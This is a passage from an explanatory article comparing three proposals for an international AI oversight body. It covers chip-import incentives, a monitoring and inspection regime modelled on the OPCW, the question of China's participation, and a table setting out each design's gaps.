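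A separate agreement would give countries a reason to take part by allowing only those that met the agency's standards to import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would keep working because chips go out of date so quickly that a country could not stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. A country that set itself up as a "compute haven", with weak rules and plenty of chips, would lose its supply.

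This would suit American allies and other countries that import chips, which could join one at a time as their regulators improved. But Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of rivalry with the United States, the chip controls and fears of espionage. Membership would therefore grow from a few friendly states to many, without one of the two main AI powers. Chinese companies also now have more chips of their own, so the offer of imports gives Beijing less reason to join than it seemed to in 2024.

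Belfield acknowledges that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but lacked strong AI rules when he wrote, might resent an unfair divide. The agency he proposes would try to reduce this resentment by promoting AI research and sharing its benefits as well as policing it. American policy is a more immediate obstacle, because the middle phases depend on US support and the US government now opposes new international bodies to oversee AI.

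Andersson Sundén and colleagues, in their work with the Alva Myrdal Centre, start instead with a treaty that many states have already signed. They would give their monitoring network and automatic alarms to a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, because they don't think that bilateral exchanges will be enough or that the IAEA should take on AI. Its inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked.

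Of the three designs, this one would probably treat small states most equally. But the proposal deliberately sets aside whether relations between the United States and China would allow such a treaty, so it does not explain how to get the two powers to sign.

| Proposal | Who starts | How it reaches many states | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Access to chips for members, pressure on others | Other states have little say |
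| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Common standards, then chip imports for those that comply | China probably stays outside |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Many states together | One inspectorate serves all members from the start | No route to the first treaty |

The monitoring layer might be the easiest part to extend gradually. The United States and China could start by exchanging chip inventories and power data in a standard format, then let other countries add their own and see at least a summary of everyone else's. Governments would still have to decide who could send inspectors when the figures looked wrong. If the first treaty left that decision to the two countries alone, they would have little reason to give it up later. Other countries would therefore do better to ask for a date by which the council must share that decision before they agree to send any data.
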